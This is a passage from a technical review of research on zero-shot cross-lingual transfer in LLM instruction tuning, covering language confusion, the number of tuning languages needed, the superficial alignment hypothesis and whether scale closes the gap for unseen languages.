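Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, studied such an English-centred model, Llama 2, which had only about 2% of its pretraining text in other languages. They tuned the 13-billion-parameter version on Dolly, a set of 15,000 English examples, and tested it in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. Native or fluent speakers graded answers to 30 requests per language from 0 to 2 on six criteria. If an answer was in the wrong language, the graders took points off for the language criterion and left the answer out of the other five scores.

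| Criterion | English | Average of French, Portuguese and Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Right language | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| Logic | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| Harmlessness | 2.00 | 1.98 |

The model usually replied in the right language and wrote fairly well, though it sometimes made up Russian words. Its factual accuracy was much worse. It could explain the rules of American sports in English but often invented them in the other languages. It also made more mistakes in calculations and had trouble finding rhymes. Some answers were correct but useless, such as the advice to install a window blind by following its instructions.

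The ability to follow instructions about the form of an answer carried over best. Chirkova and Nikoulina added demands such as "answer briefly" or "list five options" to requests and checked whether the model met them. It did so 65% of the time in Russian and 62% in English, although its answers were less helpful in Russian.

When GPT-3.5 graded a larger set of 113 requests, its helpfulness scores were 1.88 in English and 1.72 in other languages. This gap of 0.16 is much smaller than the 0.42 gap in the human graders' scores. A researcher who relied only on GPT-3.5's scores would have concluded that English tuning transfers almost completely.

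Chirkova and Nikoulina then changed one part of the recipe at a time. These are the human grades outside English:

| Recipe | Helpfulness | Right language | Fluency | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipe | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 examples (LIMA) instead of 15,000 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 1.14 | 1.87 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| 7 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.42 |
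| Translated examples added in the three languages | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.24 |

Each row is based on about 90 answers, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 may be due to chance. The drop with LIMA is too large to be explained that way. The LIMA-tuned model scored 1.60 for helpfulness in English, so testing it only in English would have shown little sign of the problem. A version tuned on a similarly small part of Dolly did about as badly, which suggests that the small number of examples caused the drop. Adding translations of Dolly into all three languages made the model answer in the right language more often but did not make its answers more accurate.

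The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered as much as the data. For full fine-tuning, a rate of 0.00001 worked well. A rate ten times lower made the answers less relevant in some languages, while one ten times higher made the model overfit to English and begin to mix languages and misspell words. Chirkova and Nikoulina argue that wrong-language answers are rare even in an English-centred model if the learning rate is chosen carefully, contrary to what Chen, Ji and colleagues had concluded. Multilingual pretraining therefore seems to make transfer more robust but not to be required for it, at least in languages with as much text available as French and Russian.

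Because these settings matter, tuning methods are hard to compare. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) reports strong transfer from English in models of up to 24 billion parameters. The methods it tests train a short prefix of added vectors and leave the model's own weights unchanged. Its authors lacked the computing power to search widely for good full fine-tuning settings, so they warn against reading their results as proof that full fine-tuning is worse.

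### Wrong language or wrong answer

*Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) shows that automatic scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because it is in the wrong language. The experiment added an irrelevant Hindi sentence to English factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B. The model switched script on 148 questions that it had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, but 120 of those answers were still correct. Exact-match scoring counted those 120 as errors and gave an apparent rate of made-up answers of 71%, compared with 47% after correction.

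The two failures also don't reliably occur together. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models from 2024 and 2025 by giving them four worked examples in one language and a task in another. Across language pairs, scores on some tasks correlated moderately with how well the models kept to the right language in a separate test, but this pattern did not hold across tasks or models. The study put the examples in the prompt rather than tuning on them, so it is only indirect evidence about tuned models.

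Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, introduced the usual term for answering in the wrong language, "language confusion", and built a benchmark for it in 15 languages. The benchmark has 2,600 prompts that are written in one language and imply an answer in the same language, which is the part closest to everyday use. Another 4,500 prompts are in English and explicitly ask for an answer in a different language.

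Language identification software checks each line of an answer, skipping lines of four words or fewer because it is unreliable on them. The line-level pass rate is the share of answers with no wrong line:

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{\text{answers with every line in the right language}}{\text{all answers}}$$

A separate check looks for stray words in the answers that pass:

$$\text{WPR} = \frac{\text{answers that pass both checks}}{\text{answers with every line in the right language}}$$

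Suppose a model gives 100 answers to Arabic prompts. If 40 contain lines in English and 6 of the other 60 contain a stray English word, the line-level pass rate is 60% and the word-level pass rate is 54 out of 60, or 90%. The word-level rate can't be interpreted without the line-level rate, because it covers only the answers that pass the line-level check. A model that answers 99 of the prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic has a word-level pass rate of 100%.

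The word check is rough. In languages such as Arabic and Chinese, it searches for lowercase English dictionary words. In languages with Latin script, it searches for characters from other scripts, so it would miss an English word in a Spanish answer. Answers also stop at 100 tokens, so a model whose tokenizer splits Hindi into small fragments produces less Hindi text per answer and has fewer chances to use a word from another language.

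These are some of the line-level pass rates for prompts and answers in the same language:

| Model | Average of 15 languages | Spanish | German | Arabic | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 95.7 | 59.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 98.3 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

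Llama 3 never answered fully in Korean, while its successor, Llama 3.1, always did. Explicit requests for another language were harder, with GPT-4o passing 92.4% of them and Llama 3.1 passing 81.4%.

### How English-only tuning causes it

The base version of Llama 3 had a pass rate of 94.7% across six Asian and Middle Eastern languages, and the chat version had 12.1%. The contrast is partly misleading, because a base model can pass by continuing the prompt in the same language. But something in Llama 3's post-training clearly pushed it towards English.

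Marchisio and colleagues tested whether English-only tuning causes language confusion by tuning the base version of Cohere's Command R on English examples alone. Its line-level pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%, and preference training in English lowered it further to 74.3%. When a tenth of the tuning examples were in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%. English-only tuning does cause confusion, but the 8-point loss is much less severe than Llama 3's collapse. The rest of Llama 3's confusion may come from its base model or from how aggressively its developers tuned it. The latter would fit Chirkova and Nikoulina's finding about learning rates.

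English-only tuning helped the model answer in another language when an English prompt explicitly asked for one. The base model passed 1.1% of these prompts, and the tuned model passed 78.3%. Requests such as "Reply in French" are themselves English instructions, which English examples teach a model to follow.

### What remained in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the leading models seldom switched language outright, and researchers had begun to count single characters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, used a translation test in Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai and measured how many responses contained any character from a script that did not belong there:

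| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Stray Latin characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Smaller open models slip into the wrong language more often, though the rate depends on whether English words count as errors. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. On Marchisio and colleagues' same-language prompts, 96.1% of answers passed if English words were allowed and 83.5% if any English counted as an error. Many of those English words are harmless, since Korean and Japanese writers also use English abbreviations and technical terms. Choo and colleagues' word pass rate measures the share of words, not answers, that pass. It was 99.65% under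 the strict rule, which means that about one word in 300 was English and that these words caused about one answer in six to fail.

These tests all assume that the right language is obvious. *OLA* (2026) deals with requests that mix two languages, where the model has to infer from context which one the user wants.

### Where the switch happens inside the model

A confusion point is the place in an answer where the first token of the wrong language appears. Marchisio and colleagues found nine in Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts. At these points, the model sampled from an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 1.6 elsewhere, where one or two tokens usually had nearly all the probability. This suggests that some confusion arises by chance during sampling. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes sampling more random, cut Command R's word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5%.

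Random sampling can't fully explain why models switch into the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues looked at the points where Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters switched and found that the wrong-language token was the most probable one 57% of the time. Always choosing the most probable token would not have prevented those switches. But a token in the right language was among the three most probable in 99% of cases.

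*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) traces how the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 arrives at the language of its answer. It uses the tuned lens, a technique that estimates which token a model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. In Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, the early and middle layers favoured English tokens even when the final answer was in the right language. The last few layers then shifted towards the language of the request. Just before a confusion point, where the output switches to the wrong language, this shift failed and English tokens remained the most likely.

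Two interventions support this account. Nie and colleagues replaced only the first wrong token in each confused answer with the token that a multilingually tuned version of Llama 3 would have chosen. The line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, so one token often determines the language of everything after it. They also switched off the 100 neurons whose influence on confusion points had shrunk most in the multilingually tuned version. Most of these neurons were probably in the last layers. The share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78%, while the score on an inference test fell by 1.5 points. This was still well below the multilingually tuned model's 98%, and Korean reached only 40%. But such a small edit could not have taught the model any Arabic or Russian, so much of the ability to answer in those languages must already have been there.

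Zhang and colleagues found a bias in the very last step, where the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Each token has a vector, and its score is

$$\text{score}_i = \lVert h\rVert \times \lVert e_i\rVert \times \cos(h, e_i)$$

Here h is the model's internal state and e_i is the token's vector. The cosine measures how well the token fits the context. The length of e_i does not depend on the context, so when two tokens fit equally well, the one with the longer vector gets the higher score. In the Qwen3 model, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens and 4.6% of Latin ones were among the longest 5% of vectors, compared with 0.14% of tokens in all other scripts. Zhang and colleagues point out that this cannot explain mixing between English and Chinese, which both have long vectors. English and German share a script, so figures grouped by script also cannot show whether vector length contributed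 to Llama 3's English replies to German requests.

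## How many tuning languages it takes

English examples teach a model much of what it needs to follow instructions in other languages, but some models tuned only on English still reply in English when prompted in another language. To address this, developers can add other languages to the tuning data. Around the start of 2024, two teams put the number of languages needed at two to four. A larger study from 2026 reports benefits from using up to ten, though it covers different tasks and its training sets grow with each added language.

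### Replacing English examples

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, looked for the smallest number of tuning languages needed to make a mostly English model useful in other languages. Their main model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. English makes up 89.7% of its pretraining documents, over 500 times the share of German, the next most common language that Meta's software could identify.

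Every version of the tuning set had 3,200 conversations from OpenAssistant. The first version was all in English. The second replaced 200 of the English conversations with Spanish ones, and later versions also swapped in 200 each of Russian, German, Chinese and French, so the last version had six languages and still had 2,200 English conversations. Training used LoRA and the same number of steps for each version.

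For the dialogue test, GPT-3.5 translated 300 English prompts and graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6 in 16 languages. Any answer in the wrong language got a 1. Kew and colleagues grouped their test languages by the amount of text in Llama 2's pretraining data:

| Group | Pretraining text | Languages across all their tests |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 2.2 to 3.4 billion tokens | German, French, Swedish, Chinese, Spanish, Russian, Italian |
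| Medium-resource | 0.2 to 1.8 billion tokens | Portuguese, Vietnamese, Korean, Finnish, Hungarian, Norwegian, Bulgarian, Slovenian |
| Low-resource | unknown, probably very little | Greek, Hindi, Icelandic |

The 200 Spanish conversations raised helpfulness significantly in high- and medium-resource languages, almost none of which were in the tuning data. Adding Russian raised it a little more, and after that the scores stayed flat. Among high- and medium-resource languages, those in the tuning data did no better than those outside it. English scores did not change.

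The low-resource languages ranked near the bottom with every mixture. Answers in these languages looked enough like the right language to pass language identification, but most were nonsense.

The same pattern appeared in three other base models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was far better in high- and medium-resource languages, often as good as in English, and levelled off after two tuning languages instead of three. It improved in low-resource languages too but remained poor. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta pretrained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, did about as well as the large Llama 2, and better in Vietnamese, Greek and Hindi, though not in Icelandic. Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on even less non-English text, was already good at French after English-only tuning. It became useful in Spanish, German and Chinese, but many of its answers in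 most other languages got the lowest grade.

In the main series, the number of languages and the number of non-English examples rise together, so Kew and colleagues separated them in two further experiments. Helpfulness rose with each added language when they kept the total number of non-English conversations at 400. Scores improved less when they added conversations without adding languages. They also replaced the native conversations with translations of the English ones and found no significant difference, so the gains from new languages did not come merely from new topics.

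### Tasks that gained little

Kew and colleagues ran four other tests. In one of them, sentence simplification, the model rewrites a difficult sentence in easier words. The results resembled those for dialogue when the whole prompt was in the test language. When the instruction was in English and only the sentence was in another language, scores were lower with every mixture.

The gains were small when the model had to copy a short answer from a passage. They disappeared on a commonsense test answered with a letter from A to E, and on natural language inference, where tuning of any kind hardly helped. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that classify text instead of writing it. Based on experiments that varied the number of tuning languages, it attributes most of the transfer to multilingual pretraining.

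The second and third tuning languages helped most on tasks where the model has to choose which language to write in. They may have taught it little more than to reply in the user's language.

### How much of the jump is a change of language

The grading rule makes such a switch look like a large gain in helpfulness. Suppose an English-tuned model answers 60% of German prompts in English, and its German answers deserve a 4. Its average is

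$$0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 1 = 2.2$$

If a few Spanish examples make the model always answer in German, its average score rises to 4 even though its German answers are no better than before.

A translation experiment gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Stap and Monz (2025), in *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, tuned a version of Llama 2 that had received extra multilingual pretraining. Their main experiments used 10, 30 or 132 translation directions, such as Czech to Japanese. They scored translation quality, normally between 0 and 1, and gave 0 to any translation in the wrong language. For directions between six languages missing from the smaller tuning sets, the base model used the wrong language 65% of the time and scored 0.253. After tuning on all 132 directions, it never used the wrong language and scored 0.739.

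Dividing 0.253 by the 35% of translations in the right language gives those translations an average score of about 0.72. Their quality therefore hardly changed, and nearly all of the rise came from switching to the right language. This comparison is rough, because the base model may have used the right language mainly for easier sentences. The wrong-language rate for these directions also fell from 65% to 31% after tuning on 30 directions between six other languages, so the switch carried over to languages outside the tuning data.

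Mathematics allows a cleaner separation, since a program can check the final number whatever language surrounds it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on 1,000 English problems, or on the same problems in English and Russian. The reward also favoured answers in the language of the problem. They tested both versions in 11 languages, with and without an explicit instruction to use the language of the question:

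| Instruction about language | Training problems | Correct | In the wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 57.8% | 75.8% |
| None | English and Russian | 58.4% | 0.4% |
| Use the question's language | English | 54.2% | 0.5% |
| Use the question's language | English and Russian | 57.9% | 0.2% |

Without the instruction, adding Russian almost eliminated wrong-language answers but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. If Yang and colleagues had marked wrong-language answers as failures, the English-trained model would have scored at most 24% and the bilingual model at least 58%.

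The rows with the instruction show a second, smaller benefit. Having to reason in the user's language lowered the English-trained model's score by 3.6 points and the bilingual model's by 0.5. Russian training seems to have made the model better at working in languages other than English, as well as more likely to use them.

Most of the improvement that Kew and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from models answering in the right language. That still matters a lot to someone who can't read English. But it weakens the case that a second tuning language is necessary, as they concluded, because there are other ways to get models to answer in the right language. Chirkova and Nikoulina got a larger Llama 2 to do so most of the time with English examples alone and a carefully chosen learning rate.

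### Forty examples in a multilingual model

The switch cannot explain the results of Shaham and colleagues, because their PaLM 2 models almost always answered in the language of the prompt, even after tuning in a single language. On their scale, a score of 50 means a model does as well as one tuned entirely in the test language.

They first replaced part of the English data with an even mix of 12 languages, keeping the total at 4,640 examples. The smallest replacement, 1% of the data, markedly improved the average score outside English with about 40 non-English examples, or roughly four per language. They also divided the whole set evenly among the 12 languages. In 8 of the 12, the resulting model did as well as or better than a model tuned only in that language, despite having a twelfth as many examples in that language. Scores in English fell as they replaced more of the English examples.

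To test unseen languages, they repeated this with only Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili alongside English. The average score also rose quickly in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, again with just 1% of the data replaced. The few dozen replacement examples included no Hebrew, so they cannot have taught the model anything about it. They may have made instruction following depend less on features of English, though the experiment does not test that explanation.

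A third experiment varied the number of tuning languages from one to six and divided the same total number of examples equally among them. The average score in the six unseen languages rose with each added language up to the fourth, reached almost 50, and then levelled off.

The order of the languages makes the figure of four less certain. Shaham and colleagues averaged results over three sequences, which started with Finnish, Swahili and Italian. English was added second in one sequence, third in another and fourth in the last, so all three included it by the fourth language, where the improvement stopped. English had also been the best single tuning language in their earlier test, and it was the only one whose examples had not gone through Google Translate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding English.

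English probably doesn't account for all of the effect. Shaham and colleagues also divided the 12 languages into six random pairs and tuned a model on each pair, with half the examples in each language. These models generally did better in the ten remaining languages than models tuned on just one language of the pair, and only one pair included English.

### Adding languages to the English data

In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of data per language fixed, so adding a language enlarged the training set instead of displacing English. They tuned five Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 22 language mixtures for each of two tasks, 220 runs in total. Every language in a mixture contributed translations of the same examples.

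One task was school mathematics, with 10,000 worked solutions per language for training and 250 test problems. The other was API calling, in which the model turns a request into a command for another program, such as a calculator or a booking system. It had 3,174 training examples per language and 399 test requests. A command counted as correct only if the function name and every argument exactly matched the answer key.

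The test languages were English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The first five were in some mixtures and absent from others. Telugu, a Dravidian language of southern India with its own script, was in none. French, German, Russian, Chinese and Thai were used only for training, to bring the largest mixture to ten languages.

These are the results of adding one language to English, compared with tuning on English alone. The gains are in percentage points:

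| Test language | Median gain, API calling | Median gain, mathematics | Comparisons won by two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.27 | 8.4 | 87.5% |
| Other languages except English | 3.38 | 1.6 | 74.4% |
| English | 0.88 | 3.4 | 75.0% |

A gain of 1.6 points in mathematics is four more problems out of 250, too few to mean much in a single run. The evidence for transfer is that bilingual models outperformed English-only ones in about three quarters of the comparisons. But those comparisons share only ten English-only models, one for each combination of base model and task, so a single English-only run that scored low by chance could skew many of them. The choice of checkpoint may also have favoured the bilingual models, because Dhaliwal and colleagues kept the checkpoint from each run with the best average accuracy in the languages it was tuned on, which for an English-only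 run meant English alone.

A change in response language explains little of the gain in mathematics, because scoring counts only the final number. It may explain part of the larger gain in API calling. Function and argument names stay in English in every language, but some argument values are translated, and a model fails if it gives an English value where the answer key has a Swahili one.

### Telugu and other distant languages

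The middle row of the table, the overall result for languages that were not added, includes Telugu, which none of the 220 runs trained on. The row's win rate of 74.4% corresponds to 119 of 160 comparisons, the total when Telugu is included, and Telugu would account for a quarter of that total. Because there is no Telugu-tuned model to compare with, the experiment does not measure how much Telugu speakers lose by being left out.

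For the other languages, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared models tuned on just two languages, one of them the test language, with models tuned on four, six or nine languages that did not include it. In Spanish and Japanese, the larger models tuned on six or nine languages did at least as well as the two-language models in every case. Those tuned on four did so in 87.5% of cases.

Bengali and Swahili depended more on being included in the fine-tuning data. Even tuning on nine other languages matched training directly on Bengali or Swahili in only 62.5% of cases, and never beat it. With two models, two tasks and two languages, that would be five cases out of eight.

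These comparisons favor the left-out languages in two ways. In mathematics, the models tuned on nine languages had 90,000 training examples, while those tuned on two had 20,000. Also, a "match" means that a statistical test found no significant difference, and with only a few hundred test items, the test could miss a deficit of several points.

Dhaliwal and colleagues also fitted a regression to all their results, controlling for model size, model family and task. Having the test language in the tuning data was associated with 8.9 points more accuracy. The number of tuning languages, L, entered as the square root of L/10, with a coefficient of 0.053. Going from one language to ten is then worth

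$$0.053 \times \left(\sqrt{10/10} - \sqrt{1/10}\right) \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 points, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 6. On these tasks, including a language was worth more than adding nine others.

As the tuning mixtures included more languages, performance mostly levelled off in high-resource languages but kept improving in low-resource ones. The one clear decline was in the smallest model, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters, which got slightly worse at API calling beyond four or five languages.

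### More languages or more data

The designs differ in what happens to the English data and to the total:

| | English examples | Total examples | Where the gains slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kew and colleagues | fall from 3,200 to 2,200 | 3,200 throughout | after two or three languages |
| Shaham and colleagues, one to six languages | about 770 in the largest mixture | 4,640 throughout | after about four |
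| Dhaliwal and colleagues, mathematics | 10,000 whenever English is included | 10,000 to 100,000 | early for high-resource languages, not by ten for low-resource ones |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 throughout | 1,000 to 8,000 | after two, with small gains up to eight |

Differences in study design explain part of the disagreement over English. English scores fell when Shaham and colleagues removed most of the English examples, held steady when Kew and colleagues removed less than a third, and usually rose when Dhaliwal and colleagues removed none. The losses therefore seem to come from having less English data, not from interference by other languages.

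Adding languages also enlarges the training set, and extra data might help in any language. Yang and colleagues checked this by comparing training sets of equal size. Doubling the number of English problems raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 55.8%, while adding Russian translations of the original problems instead raised it to 57.9%. Extra data alone gave a little under half of the gain from adding Russian. With three times the original data, English alone reached 57.1% and a mixture of English, Russian and French reached 58.4%, so the advantage of using more languages shrank from 2.1 points to 1.3.

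Extra data probably explains less of what Dhaliwal and colleagues found. Their translations repeat the same problems, whereas Yang and colleagues added new English problems. Dhaliwal and colleagues also trained each model for up to six passes through its data and kept the best checkpoint, so the English-only models had ample time to learn all they could from their examples.

Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, found that whether mixing languages helps can depend on the total number of examples. They tuned a European model with 7 billion parameters on Bactrian-X, with 64,000 examples in each of English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. The full five-language set did better across the five languages than any single-language set. Its largest advantage was 0.99 points on a 10-point scale, over the Italian set. But when they sampled the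 mixture down to the size of a single-language set, it did worse than the single-language sets. With about 1,000 examples in total, the mixture was ahead again. A larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, mostly gained from mixing languages, including at equal size. They graded each model only once, with GPT-4 as the judge, so small differences between mixtures are uncertain.

The amount of data per language may also explain why including a language in the tuning set made little difference in Kew and colleagues' study but raised scores by 8 or 9 points in Dhaliwal and colleagues'. Two hundred conversations are enough to teach a model to reply in the user's language, and this works about equally well for languages outside the set. Ten thousand worked solutions in Swahili also give the model practice with Swahili number words, units and phrasing, which helps less in Japanese. This explanation remains a guess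 because nobody has varied the amount of data per language and the type of task together. Ji and Chen, who tuned on up to 52 languages, also increased the total amount of data with each language they added.

A developer who wants a chat model to answer in the right language can get most of the benefit by tuning on two to four languages, if pretraining covered the others well. Tuning on more languages somewhat improves accuracy on mathematics or API calls in a language like Bengali, and including Bengali examples helps more.

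### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. If this is right, instruction tuning should need only a small set of good examples and a small number of languages.

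"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and had people compare its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. People generally preferred its answers to those of the same base model tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples, and in 43% of cases they liked them at least as much as GPT-4's. This shows that 1,000 examples can produce a good chat model, but it doesn't show that further training can teach only format.

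Kew and colleagues extended the hypothesis to languages, proposing that a few multilingual examples also teach the model a simple mapping from the language of the request to the language of the answer. The model can then use whatever it learned about that language in pretraining. This explanation fits their main results well. Unseen languages gained as much as seen ones, tasks with a fixed set of answers did not gain, and performance in Icelandic stayed poor because the model had learned little of it in pretraining.

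A mapping between languages explains the work on mathematics less well. It does not explain why bilingual training also raised accuracy when both of Yang and colleagues' models answered in the right language.

Weber and colleagues present their 7-billion-parameter model as a counterexample to the hypothesis. The model scored near the bottom of the scale when tuned on 1,030 LIMA examples per language, translated from English, and higher when tuned on Bactrian-X. They conclude that models of this size need large tuning sets. Mixtral did well with either dataset, so they suggest that the hypothesis holds better for more capable models.

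Their own control weakens this conclusion. When they cut Bactrian-X down to the size of LIMA, the model still generally did better than with LIMA, though not as well as with the full Bactrian-X set, so the kind of example mattered as well as the number. LIMA's answers are long and come mostly from web forums, while those in Bactrian-X are shorter and were written by GPT-3.5. The base model was also an intermediate checkpoint that scored at most 2.2 out of 10 before tuning, and Weber and colleagues suspect that pretraining had left it weak in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Under the hypothesis, a weak model should stay weak after 1,000 examples, but the improvement from 1,030 to 64,000 examples per language is harder to explain.

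Part of the difficulty is that the superficial alignment hypothesis is vague. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies showed that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), supporters have argued separately that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt is enough. Terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" also lack a precise definition. If a model solves more problems in Thai after training in English and Russian, readers can disagree about whether training added a new ability or exposed an old one.

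## Whether more data and larger models close the gap

Developers can try to help languages missing from the fine-tuning data by adding more examples in the languages they chose or by starting from a larger base model. Shimabucoro and colleagues tested both in 2025. They concluded that more data improves seen and unseen languages together without closing the gap between them, and that the gap narrows in larger models. Their scores for individual languages suggest a different reading of the first result, because most of the gap existed before the models were tuned on any of the "seen" languages.

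### Three models and three tasks

The base models were Cohere's Aya 23, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Every run used full fine-tuning on 10,000 English examples plus 0 to 5,000 each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, with the same number for all four. The largest set therefore had 30,000 examples. No set included Arabic, Korean or Portuguese.

Shimabucoro and colleagues tuned separate models for three tasks:

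| Task | Tuning examples | Test in each language | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | user prompts from ShareGPT, answered by Cohere's Command R+ | 200 prompts | GPT-4o's grade from 1 to 5, with a 1 for any answer in the wrong language |
| Summarisation | articles and summaries from XL-Sum | 250 articles | ROUGE-L, the overlap with a reference summary |
| Mathematics | worked solutions from mCoT-MATH | 250 school problems, with eight solved examples in the prompt | share of correct answers |

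### Where more examples stop helping

The smaller Aya model improved at instruction following and summarisation until it had about 400 examples per added language, and then levelled off. In mathematics, its average accuracy over all eight languages rose from 25% to 37% with 400 examples per language, and peaked at 41% with 5,000.

Llama fits that pattern less well. Its average in mathematics rose from 19% to 40% with the first 100 examples per language, then varied between 39% and 45% with no clear trend. Its Spanish score rose from 19% to 50%. A hundred solved problems can hardly have taught it Spanish or arithmetic, so they probably helped it use skills it already had.

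The 35-billion-parameter model improved little, however many examples were added. Its average grade for instruction following was 4.26 after English-only tuning and never exceeded 4.34 in later runs. Scores levelled off after 200 to 400 examples per language in all three tasks.

To test whether runs that score higher in seen languages also score higher in unseen ones, Shimabucoro and colleagues ranked the runs by their average score in each group and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical.

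| Task | Aya, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Aya, 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

In the small models the two groups mostly rise and fall together, except in summarisation with Aya, where the correlation is not significant. The correlation of 0.67 comes from only eight runs and falls just short of significance on the usual two-sided test, although the paper marks it as significant. The lower correlations at 35 billion parameters don't necessarily mean weaker transfer, because when all the runs score about the same, their order is mostly noise.

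### A gap that came before the data

A correlation can be perfect while one group stays far behind the other, so the size of the gap needs a separate calculation. These are the average grades for instruction following, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Model | Examples per added language | Seen languages | Unseen languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, 7 billion | 0 | 3.62 | 3.49 | 0.13 |
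| Aya, 7 billion | 400 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 0.15 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0 | 2.61 | 1.89 | 0.71 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 400 | 2.82 | 2.06 | 0.77 |

In the rows with 0 examples, the tuning data contained none of the seven languages. Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, the four added later, already scored higher than the other three, so tuning on them cannot have caused that lead. It may come from pretraining, the test prompts or a judge that is stricter in some languages.

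A difference-in-differences calculation separates this head start from the effect of the added data. It takes the gain in the seen languages and subtracts the gain in the unseen ones. For Aya this gives

$$(3.90 - 3.62) - (3.75 - 3.49) \approx 0.02$$

Languages in the data and those left out shared almost all of the gain. Portuguese, which was left out, gained more (0.19) than Spanish (0.13) or French (0.12), which were included. Comparing gains cancels out any influence that shifts a language's scores by the same amount before and after, such as a harsh judge. The comparison still relies on the assumption that both groups would have gained equally if neither had been in the data. That may be wrong, since Chinese started at 3.10 and had more room to improve than the others.

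Llama's gap was more than five times as large at the start, yet the same calculation gives only 0.05, and the result is also 0.05 with 5,000 examples per language. Llama's large initial gap mostly reflects which languages are in each group. After English-only tuning, it scored 1.44 in Arabic and 1.54 in Korean, close to the minimum of 1. It scored 2.70 in Portuguese, compared with 1.71 in Japanese and 2.21 in Chinese.

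Shimabucoro and colleagues write that the initial gap between seen and unseen languages "effectively remains constant" across all tasks, but in mathematics it grew for the smaller Aya model. Between 0 and 5,000 examples per language, accuracy rose from 23% to 46% in the seen languages and from 20% to 29% in the unseen ones, so the gap widened by 14 points. Some of that increase comes from an odd result in Korean, where accuracy fell from 34% to 18% between the last two runs. At 2,000 examples, the gap had widened by only 4 points. The problems in the three unseen languages were machine-translated, which could lower their scores but would not by itself make the gap grow. The larger Aya model also solved 60% of the Arabic problems after English-only tuning, so most of them must be solvable.

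### How much identical runs differ

A difference of 0.02 means little without knowing how much scores change when nothing else does. The three English-only runs of the smaller Aya model, whose Korean grades differed by up to 0.25 points, also vary in the gap between the two groups of languages. Two of them were starting points for separate experiments on script:

| English-only run | Languages later seen | Unseen languages | Gap |
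|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 3.62 | 3.49 | 0.13 |
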